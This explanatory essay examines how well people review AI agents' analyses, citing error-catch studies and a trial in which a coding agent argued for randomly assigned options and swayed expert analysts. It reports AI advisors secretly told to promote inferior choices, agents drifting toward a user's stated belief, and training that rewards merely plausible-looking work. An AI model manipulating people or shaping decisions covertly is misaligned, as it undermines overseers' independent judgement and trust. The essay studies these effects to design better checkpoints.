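Medical journals measured how many errors reviewers catch long before AI wrote papers. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight (25%). Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group didn't know it was in a study, and it did not do noticeably worse than the others.

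*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33% of the total. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises another trial, in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors and 68% failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

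These figures count only the errors that reviewers wrote about, and a journal reviewer who finds a fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing the other errors. But this can't explain all of the misses, since reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did.

Schroter and colleagues' reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments at random. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject one. The readmission error is similar, because an exclusion undoes the random assignment. The hospital's reviewer has a harder job than the journal's because the agent's report doesn't mention the exclusion.

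Training reviewers helped only a little. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes how the same trial assigned some reviewers to a workshop and others to a self-taught package. Soon afterwards, both groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group, but according to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes open peer review, the benefit was no longer apparent after six months. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. A hospital that trains its reviewers once therefore can't count on them to catch many more errors the following year.

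### Spreadsheets and teams of reviewers

Checking a spreadsheet is closer to checking an agent's analysis, because a wrong formula is usually a silent error. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes an experiment by Warren Anderson in which 65 people with an average of nearly seven years' experience looked for 15 planted errors. They caught 37% of them. Detection rates ranged from 2% for a date problem to 58% for a formula that left out a variable. Only 15% of people noticed a number stored as text, while 82% of the checking programs flagged it. Students tended to miss a very similar error, a sorting mistake, in WaitGPT's code-only version. Ordinary software can look for errors like these before a person sees the analysis.

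Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because people who plant them tend to pick simple ones. Aurigemma and Panko avoided this problem by using spreadsheets in which students had made their own mistakes. Forty-four other students each checked one spreadsheet, knowing that it might or might not contain errors. Together they found 54 of the 97 errors (56%), close to the results of earlier studies with planted errors.

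People caught 69% of execution errors, where the author had the right plan but slipped while typing, and 48% of planning errors, where the plan itself was wrong. Planning errors made up 81 of the 97 errors. An agent's bad analytic decisions are mostly planning errors, so a test that plants typing slips will overestimate how many of those decisions reviewers catch. The two checking programs in this study were of almost no help, raising five helpful flags in 970 opportunities.

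Groups of reviewers catch more errors than individuals, but fewer than they would if each person missed errors independently. In an experiment that Panko ran in 1999, described in *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and groups of three found 83%. Three independent reviewers would have found about 95%, because the probability of all three missing an error would be 0.37³, or about 5%. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a study of software code in which individuals found 23% of the errors and teams of three found 44%. Independent reviewers would have found 54%. People tend to miss the same errors, presumably because some are harder to see than others.

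The group's gain seems to come from pooling lists rather than from discussion. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the separate work of every possible trio of its participants and found that the trios would have corrected 81% of the errors, almost the same as Panko's groups that met. Three people can therefore review an agent's decision separately, without meeting. Their false alarms will also add up, so someone still has to check the combined list.

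Rushing is costly. *Sarbanes-Oxley* also cites figures from software inspection, where hasty inspectors found errors in 1.3% of lines and unhurried ones in 2.0%.

### AI reviewers and missing steps

An AI model can also serve as the extra reader, but the share of errors caught varies widely between systems. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems caught about 71% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers, while two freely available models built for reviewing caught less than 3% in either field.

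These rates are well above those of the journal reviewers, though the papers and errors were different. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) provides a better test of whether AI adds something to human review, using real software bugs. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the code and 64.2% of those they had missed and found only later, so the missed bugs were harder for the AI too.

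Adding more AI reviewers has the same drawback as adding more people. Pooling all of Litvak's systems raised the total from 71 to 93, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges that so often made the same mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes.

The seven errors that all of Litvak's systems missed were omissions, where he had deleted information from a paper. Virk and Liu's business users also had trouble catching omissions, as did the students who tested WaitGPT, though to a lesser extent. The likely reason, given in *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, is that the reader has to recognise something that isn't there.

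Anderson's spreadsheet result seems to contradict this, since people caught the omitted variable more often than any other error. Perhaps the labels and inputs around the formula reminded them of what belonged in it. Clinicians checking a draft note have a similar aid, their memory of the visit. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

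Cochrane found that emailing journal reviewers a reminder to use a checklist probably had little or no effect on how completely authors reported their studies. A separate reminder may also do little for people reviewing an agent's analysis, but the row counts on the approval card can serve as the reminder instead.

### False alarms

Few of these studies measured how often reviewers object to something correct. Litvak didn't count his AI systems' false alarms, and Virk and Liu give only examples, including a real estate manager who wanted more data for testing a model than for training it. The students who tested WaitGPT raised only one false alarm.

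A survey by Databox, a company that sells AI analytics software, suggests a much higher rate. In *Using AI You Don’t Trust* (2026), business users saw an AI-written summary with the data behind it and picked its problems from a list of three real errors and three false ones. Five per cent found all three errors and 25% found none. The published percentages imply that users found about one of the three errors on average. However, 28% picked at least one false problem, and 14% said that a correct average was wrong.

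Databox discloses the test's format and the job titles of its respondents, who numbered just over 100. Its published account doesn't reproduce the summary or explain how respondents were recruited, and the company benefits if readers conclude that ordinary AI tools are unsafe for analytics. The test also gave respondents the possible errors, which never happens in a real analysis. The survey is a reason to measure false alarms, but its figures are too poorly documented to use in the value formula.

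### Correcting a score that is plainly wrong

Finding an error only helps if the reviewer then changes the decision. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each saw one student's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as right or wrong, so the fair score was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the proposed score too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The study randomly attributed the proposed score to a colleague or an AI. The teachers then gave their own score.

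The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' scores were from the fair score. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Proposed score | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When a score was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought the score came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. Goulas and colleagues report 22%, from a model that adjusts for the teachers' backgrounds and counties. When the score was too lenient, labeling it as an AI's made no significant difference.

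Teachers' final scores were still 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair score even though the answers were already marked, and this gap is more striking than the effect of the label. Some of the gap may come from teachers' own judgement, such as giving partial credit for effort, and no group graded the exercise without a proposed score. The study can therefore show that the AI label increased deferral to harsh scores, but not how much teachers deferred in total.

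It is unclear why harshness should matter. Goulas and colleagues attribute this to a strict AI seeming more competent, but they also report that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. If strictness does make an AI look competent, an agent that discards incomplete records might look more competent too, but nobody has tested this on data analyses.

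### Which catch rates can be compared

| Study | Reviewers | Type of error | Warning given | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virk and Liu, first survey | 10 business users | An AI's own flaws, described in words | Warning on every task, and a bonus | 50% for the single price; 0% for some flaws |
| Xie and colleagues, code only | 12 postgraduate students | An AI's mistakes in short analyses | Asked to judge each analysis | 58% |
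| Queen and colleagues, paper and code | 4 people | 36 false statements planted in an agent's paper | Asked to find errors | 0.7% |
| Queen and colleagues, with audit agent | 4 people | The same 36 | Asked to find errors | 9.7% |
| Godlee et al. | 221 journal reviewers | 8 weaknesses planted in a medical paper | None described | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 journal reviewers | 9 major errors planted in each of three papers | None described | 29–33% |
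| Anderson, in Aurigemma and Panko | 65 spreadsheet users | 15 errors planted in a spreadsheet | Asked to inspect it | 37% |
| Aurigemma and Panko | 44 students | 97 errors that other students had made | Told there might be errors | 56% |
| Panko's 1999 experiment, in *Sarbanes-Oxley* | Students, alone and in threes | Errors planted in a spreadsheet | Asked to find errors | 63% alone, 83% in threes |
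| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | One wrong score | None described | Not a catch rate: 1.4 to 1.9 of 3 points left uncorrected |

Most of the fair comparisons are within a single study. The best is from Goulas and colleagues, whose large random groups differed only in the label. Panko had students check the same spreadsheet alone and then in groups of three. Queen and colleagues' two groups had the same paper and the same hour, so comparing them is a fair but very small test of the audit agent and its record together. Virk and Liu's two surveys don't offer a comparison this good.

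The rates in the last column aren't comparable because the tasks differed. Students caught 56% of errors and *BMJ* reviewers 29%, but the students checked a small spreadsheet for a task with one right answer, while the reviewers had to assess a whole medical paper. No study gave experts and business users the same AI analysis, so the column also doesn't show whether experts catch more.

It also doesn't show whether an AI's errors are harder to catch than a person's. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that they will be, because training on human feedback rewards an AI for work that looks right to human judges. This is plausible, and if true, reviewers would catch a smaller share of agents' errors than the older rates suggest. Testing it would require giving the same reviewers comparable errors made by people and by agents.

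The effect of a warning is also uncertain. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduced a biased AI's influence on people's decisions in experiments set in a medical context. All of Virk and Liu's participants received the warning, so their low rates show that a warning isn't enough, but not whether it helped.

The table's main limitation for judging a checkpoint is that nearly all its reviewers had to search a whole document, whereas a reviewer with an approval card answers a question about one named decision. A nurse who knows when the clinic records severity scores could do far better than 29% on that question, while a statistician who doesn't know could do far worse. Until the hospital has tested its own reviewers, it can use the journals' 25 to 33% as a rough guess for someone who reads the agent's full report without a card.

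## How the agent's preference shapes the reviewer's choice

A reviewer who catches every error still has to choose between defensible options, and a catch rate doesn't measure how they choose. The danger is that they defer to the agent. Agreeing with the agent doesn't prove deferral, so researchers have to change which option the agent favours and see whether reviewers' choices change too. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with professional analysts and the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic made Claude Code and also ran the study.

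### A coin flip for each decision

The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of one thing on another. Each played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative whose members could sign up for an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. It would extend the service if productivity rose by about 3 to 4%, but it hadn't said how to measure productivity.

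The analysts worked with the agent for about an hour, making four analytic decisions, each with two defensible options, and then a recommendation. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. The agent received its side in a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user doesn't see. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, the agent had to stay honest, leave the data unchanged and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its side. None of the analysts suspected that the researchers had set the agent's opinions.

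The options in the table come from the study, as reproduced in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026). The percentages come from a Chinese news article, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), and the last column is calculated from those percentages.

| Decision | One option | The other option | Went with the agent | Effect of the agent's side, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
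| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | about 84 |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally | Give more weight to farms that produce more | 90% | about 80 |
| Comparison method | Compare how farms changed after joining with how other farms changed (difference-in-differences) | Compare the farms' levels directly, with statistical adjustment | 82% | about 64 |
| Farms covered | Only the farms that enrolled | The full membership | 81% | about 62 |
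| **All four** | | | **86%** | **72** |

Analysts followed the agent most often when choosing the outcome. The board's question can't be answered until someone makes that choice, because it determines what productivity means. In this trial a person made it, but nine times in ten the person chose the option that a coin flip had assigned the agent to prefer. This is awkward for the earlier advice that decisions which define the question should always go to a person.

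### From 86% to 72 points

If the agent had no influence, its side would match the analyst's choice half the time, because a coin picked the side. The 86% should therefore be compared with 50%, not with zero. Herdağdelen and colleagues' main measure avoids this problem by comparing the two groups that the coin created. Let $a$ be the share of analysts who choose option A when the agent favours A, and $b$ the share who choose A when the agent favours B. The effect is

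$$a - b$$

Suppose the agent favours yield per hectare for 100 analysts and yield per cost for another 100. If 96 of the first group and 24 of the second choose yield per hectare, the effect is 96 − 24 = 72 points. In the first group 96 people went with the agent, and in the second 76 did, which makes 172 of 200, or 86%. The two figures describe the same result. With groups of equal size, the share who go with the agent is always

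$$\frac{a + (1 - b)}{2} = \frac{1 + (a - b)}{2}$$

so 86% implies an effect of 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72. It doesn't matter that most people in this invented example prefer yield per hectare. A popular option raises $a$ and $b$ together, and the subtraction removes it.

The 72-point effect is what we would see if 72% of choices followed the agent's preference and the other 28% were the same regardless. The coin would match half of that 28% by chance, so 72 + 14 = 86% of choices would match in total. (If some analysts chose an option because the agent opposed it, the share who followed the agent would have to be higher than 72%.) 新智元 gives a 95% interval of 60 to 83 points, and even the low end is a very large effect in a group of 50 people.

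### The recommendation

The agent's influence on the recommendation itself looks much weaker. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also estimate that the agent's preference made analysts 23 points more likely to give a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate (p = 0.110). With fifty people, the study was too small to distinguish effects of this size from zero.

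The technical decisions on which the analysts gave way had mostly settled the recommendation already, so the analysts had less control over it than it might appear. Each of the four decisions could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4%. An analyst whose choices led to an estimate of 7% would find it hard to recommend ending the service, whatever the agent preferred.

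An exploratory analysis supports this reading. Among analysts who recommended either extending or ending the service (a one-year trial was also possible), the four coin flips predicted 82% of the recommendations, without any information about the analyst or the final coin. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

Approval at the end of an analysis comes too late to keep the agent's preference from shaping the choice between options. The hospital's director could think hard about the agent's final report on the follow-up calls and reach an independent view, but that view would still rest on an outcome definition that the agent picked.

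### Analysts who already had a view

KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its opinion before the analyst had taken a position. Many analysts probably had no opinion yet. On 39% of the decisions, the analyst never took a position of their own or asked about alternatives. Much of the 72-point effect may therefore come from analysts who had no preference and accepted the first reasonable proposal.

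That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also swayed analysts who already had a preference. In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. Of these analysts, 60% switched when the agent then argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed. The paper reports the difference as 53 points and statistically significant, but the percentages would fit as few as 12 switches out of 20 and 1 out of 18.

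In one case, it took little to get an analyst to accept the agent's preference. The analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing an analysis plan before opening the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the decisions, as assigned by coin flips. According to 新智元's retelling of a post by Tamkin, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

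### Whose reasons they gave

After the task, the analysts answered a survey about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at the conversation. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, including 35% who considered it mostly or entirely theirs.

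It is easy to read too much into these figures. The survey asked for reasons, and "yield per hectare is what farmers actually track" is a reason no matter who thought of it first, so reviewers who didn't mention the agent weren't necessarily denying its influence. Some of the agent's arguments are also standard ones that a trained analyst could have produced alone, so part of the 77% would probably have appeared without the agent, though this explains the near-verbatim answers less well.

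The survey does establish that an outsider can learn very little about who made a choice from its written justification. The analysts' confidence is no more informative. On a scale where 100 meant staking their professional reputation on the result, analysts who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who went against it at least once averaged 73.

People show the same pattern without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

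### Influence without error

Both options in each decision were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent was not making a mistake. The trial measures influence, and its 86% figure does not measure how often people accept an agent's errors. Studies of tasks with right answers, such as the one in which teachers corrected wrong scores, address that question.

The trial also cannot distinguish analysts who were persuaded from those who went along. Analysts who are convinced by a good argument for yield per hectare aren't deferring in the strict sense, because they are responding to the argument rather than to the agent's preference. The survey answers are consistent with persuasion, but also with analysts who went along and adopted a reason afterwards. For someone relying on the analysis, the difference is smaller than it seems, because if the coin had landed the other way, the agent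 would have argued equally well for the other option and most of the same analysts would have accepted that argument.

This deference may not have been a problem. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and the board had given them no guidance, so it was reasonable to accept a competent colleague's suggestion. A tired human consultant might do the same with a junior's draft. The trial had no human colleague arguing the same sides, so it doesn't show that people defer more to an agent than to a person.

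Two things make the deference worse than it first appears. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might pick the other option, so some participants may not have realised how open the decision was. The choices also changed what the board would do, so somebody who knew the cooperative ought to have made them. A real reviewer with that knowledge may defer less. The nurse at the hospital's clinic has a reason to care whether the outcome covers 30 days or 90, while the analysts had no comparable stake in hectares.

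The trial has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the researchers told the agent to take a side and argue for it, which an ordinary agent may do less persistently. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registration is meant to keep researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives a striking result. Registering late hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason not to rely on the borderline results for the recommendation.

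#### Does expertise protect people?

Experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. With 50 people, the trial could detect only a large difference between experienced and inexperienced analysts, so this is weak evidence that expertise makes no difference.

Expertise seems to help reviewers more when the agent's choice could be wrong than when it is defensible. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data science hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some completeness to break the task down and examine the agent's output. An expert can recognise an invalid solution because it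 conflicts with something they know, but a defensible option doesn't, so the same scrutiny gives them no reason to object.

Experts don't always follow AI, though. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish family doctors assessed the risk of a urinary tract infection. An AI diagnosis persuaded them less than an equally good rapid test did. Unlike the cooperative's analysts, the doctors had a familiar alternative and a question they deal with routinely.

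At the other extreme, advice can move people towards options that are plainly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the AI advisors had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. These advisors raised the odds that people preferred it by roughly five to eight times, and more than three quarters of participants still called them helpful. The participants were consumers rather than analysts, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will resist an agent's preference when it is indefensible.

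### The analysts who worked without AI

Another 11 analysts did the farming task without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which analysts had used the agent found severe flaws in method or coding in 6 of these 11 analyses (55%), compared with 3 of the 50 (6%) done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

Chance would produce a gap this wide about once in 2,000 times, by Fisher's exact test. But 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI. If so, nobody assigned the groups at random, and this comparison is much weaker than the one between the agent's two sides. People who turn down an AI tool may differ in skill, motivation or familiarity with modern software. The rate for the 11 is also imprecise and could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

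Still, the agent probably prevented some errors. Claude Opus 4.8 writes code well, and many of the errors that spoil an hour-long analysis are coding mistakes. So the agent probably both made the analyses sounder and decided what they measured. Removing it to protect the analysts' independence would not be worthwhile if the errors came back. The remedies worth trying would let the agent keep doing the work but restrict the opinions it gives the analysts.

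### Where an agent's preference comes from

The agent has preferences even in an ordinary analysis, where no coin flip assigns it a side. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran it without an assigned side, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. So outside the trial, most users of this agent would be given arguments for the same options. Human teams given the same data often disagree, which at least alerts readers that the answer depends on analytic choices. If several hospitals used one agent to evaluate their follow-up calls, their results might agree because the agent had defined readmission the same way each time, and the agreement would look like independent confirmation.

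An agent's preference can also come from the person who asks. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* reports that stating a belief shifted a coding agent's conclusions towards it, even without a request for a particular result. After exploring the data, the agents tended to select final analyses that matched the belief. If a manager writes "we think the calls are working", the agent's methodological recommendation may later reflect that opinion.

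Evidence conflicts on whether a stated belief changes an agent's estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two agents analysed the effect of immigration on support for welfare, with and without a stated anti-immigration view. Their average estimates barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, while human researchers' estimates differed in the direction of their politics. The effect of a stated belief probably depends on the agent, the wording and how much freedom the task leaves.

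*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tests that last factor directly. An agent running on the model GLM-5.2 analysed identical medical data under two descriptions, one in which a harmful effect fitted what the model already believed (the exposure was alcohol) and one in which it did not. How often the agent concluded that there was harm differed by 88 percentage points between the two descriptions. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt specified the total causal effect as the target, and to 54 when it also identified which variables had been measured after the exposure and so might be consequences of it.

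Precise instructions therefore help, and they take effect before the agent can argue with anyone. If the cooperative's board had defined productivity as yield per hectare, the analysts would have had one fewer decision on which to follow a coin flip. But 54 points is still a large gap, and a client can settle in advance only the decisions it knows about. For the others, the checkpoint has to limit the agent's influence.

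### Asking for the reviewer's view first

The most obvious remedy is for reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the agent's. This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose ingredients that would lower the carbohydrates in a meal. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. One design collected people's answers before showing the suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request.

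Together, these designs made people rely less on wrong suggestions than they did when shown the suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, people rated the designs less favourably, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The reviewers who most need such a design are likely to complain if a hospital introduces it.

In a later experiment, *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When an option can be wrong, this means reviewers reject some good advice along with the bad. The problem is much smaller when every option is defensible, because a reviewer who rejects the agent's option still has a sound one.

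The farming trial gives some idea of how much a prior view protects people from the agent's influence on that kind of decision. In the 38 cases where the analyst stated a view first, the agent's preference shifted the final choice by about 54 points. The average across all cases was 72 points, so if the 50 analysts made about 200 decisions in all, the effect in the remaining cases must have been about 76 points. The effect was smaller when analysts stated a view first, but the agent still moved most of those it disagreed with. Stating a view may not explain any of this difference, because the analysts who spoke first presumably had the firmest opinions.

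The analyst with the 40-minute plan did everything a view-first checkpoint requires, but the plan was dropped because the agent then argued for the other side and nobody argued for the plan. A checkpoint that asks for the reviewer's view first therefore also needs a rule for what the agent may do after the reviewer answers. When the choice is between defensible options, the agent doesn't need to argue. It can carry out the reviewer's choice and also report the result under the alternative.

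### Arguing both sides

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the strongest argument for each option. This is attractive because, in their results, the agent had its influence by making an honest case for one option and leaving out the other. Turner, a data scientist who writes about AI tools, proposes putting a similar rule in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that coding agents read. The agent would state its choices explicitly and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

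No trial has yet measured how much this reduces deferral on analytic decisions. In the nearest evidence, an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people gave an extreme but defensible result less weight after seeing other analyses beside it. But they saw alternative results, not competing arguments, and were estimating a number rather than choosing a method.

Reviewers can also defer to an agent that gives them a list of options with reasons, if it ranks the options. *Atlas* (2026) examines how researchers follow long agent runs. One researcher's agent sometimes set out the possible decisions with its rationale for each, and the researcher reported taking its top recommendation 80% of the time. This is one person's recollection rather than a measurement, and the recommendations may have been good, but it looks much like the behaviour in the trial. Participants in *Atlas* also delegated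 more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant to their question, so visible reasoning can lead people to give an agent more freedom as well as more scrutiny.

Balance is also hard to judge from inside a conversation. An agent that prefers yield per hectare could list three concrete advantages for it and offer only a vague sentence about efficiency for yield per cost. Describing the options at equal length and in random order would remove the crudest bias. A second agent, told to argue only for the neglected option, might reduce the bias further, but it would probably share the first agent's defaults if it ran on the same model.

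### Hiding the recommendation

The agent can also withhold its preference so that the reviewer can't defer to it. This is easy to do, but it removes only one source of influence. By a late checkpoint, the agent has already run the analysis under one option, and that option tends to look like the default. The approval card described earlier has this flaw because it labels option A "current choice". For a decision between defensible options, the software should remove the label and shuffle the order.

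The agent also decides which options to list. If it never mentions returns within 90 days, hiding its preference for 30 days doesn't help the reviewer consider 90. Someone other than the agent, or at least several independent runs, should supply the alternatives.

Hiding the agent's opinion does harm when one of the options is an error. Suppose the reviewer wants to drop the patients with no severity score, and the agent has noticed that the score dates from after discharge. The agent should say so immediately, because its ability to notice such errors probably kept severe flaws down to 3 in 50. The rule must require the agent to report evidence that an option is wrong, and to withhold its preference between options that are not.

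An agent could get round that rule by presenting a preference as a correction, since many methodological arguments sound like claims of error, such as "comparing levels ignores how the farms differed before they joined". The reviewer can ask for something checkable, such as the date on which the clinic records the score or a count of the affected patients. If the agent can offer only a general argument that one method is better, the reviewer should treat the decision as a choice rather than a correction.

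### A checkpoint for the outcome definition

Combining these remedies for the hospital's choice between 30 and 90 days would look like this:

1. Before the run, the agent asks the manager what the hospital will use the answer for. It lists both periods in random order and recommends neither.
2. The manager picks one and writes a sentence explaining why, for example that the hospital's contract penalises returns within 30 days.
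3. The agent shows one argument for each period, of similar length, along with any evidence that either would be an error here.
4. The manager keeps the choice or changes it, and the software saves both answers.
5. The agent runs the analysis as instructed and adds the result for the other period, without reopening the discussion.

The manager's sentence in the second step matters more than the order of the screens. A reason based on the hospital's contract comes from outside the conversation, and a general argument for longer follow-up doesn't rebut it. A manager who can't think of such a reason has learned that the hospital hasn't decided what it wants to know. The manager should then ask whoever will act on the result, before the agent offers to settle the question.

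All this takes a few minutes per decision, which is practical for the two or three choices that define the question but far too slow for 18. KIberblick reports that the trial's researchers reached a similar conclusion. They say a signature on a recommendation is becoming weaker evidence of independent judgement, so teams should decide which choices need a person's own view and set aside time for those.

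## When approval becomes routine

Setting time aside for a decision helps only if the reviewer still examines it after approving fifty others. Even a careful reviewer can start rubber-stamping through a series of sensible responses to an agent that is usually right.

### How examination fades

Suppose the hospital goes on to use its agent every week, and the same manager approves its decisions. Her attention would probably fade like this:

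1. Most requests are sound. She reads the first 30 closely, finds nothing wrong, and comes to expect the same of the next one.
2. Approving costs one click. Rejecting means working out what is wrong, explaining it and waiting for a new run.
3. She begins to rely on quick signs of quality, such as whether the explanation reads well.
4. An error arrives that looks like the sound requests before it, and she approves it. A silent error brings no complaint, so her experience still suggests that approving is safe.

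Programmers already take shortcuts like the one in step 3. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Some of this decline in scrutiny is rational. In the earlier calculation, a 15-minute review saved 1.75 hours on average when one decision in ten was wrong, reviewers caught half of the errors and each error wasted 40 hours. If only one decision in a hundred is wrong, the same review saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 40 = 0.2 hours and takes 0.25, a net loss of three minutes. A manager who stops reading closely at that point is right about the average request, but she is wrong to treat the request about missing severity scores as average. She also spends her own time on the review, while an error she misses may waste other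 people's time.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants where operators watched over automatic controls. She wrote that even highly motivated people can't watch for a rare fault for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do it. But somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators don't monitor a system effectively once it has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

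Psychologists call this kind of insufficient checking automation complacency. A related tendency, automation bias, is to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. It can lead a reviewer to approve a bad exclusion because the agent proposed it, or to overlook a missing one because the agent raised no warning. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. A manager who approves decisions between meetings is therefore prone to complacency, however experienced she is.

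### Why people miss rare errors

Bainbridge's operators could let their attention drift because the display didn't require an answer. But people also miss rare things when they have to answer every time, as they do at a checkpoint. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in 2005 with a mock baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Later experiments have found the same effect with driving hazards and medical images.

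Trained professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of the scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

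The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the number of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings. But they had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. They also seem to have been more willing to call a scan abnormal when cancer was common. The false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, although that difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues point out that demanding more evidence before reporting something rare usually makes sense. The same habit does harm in cancer screening and at a checkpoint meant to catch serious errors.

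Reviewers may also be more likely to miss rare kinds of error. In an airport-security game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees bad joins could become good at catching them and still miss an error that might come up once in several years, such as an exclusion that undoes a random assignment.

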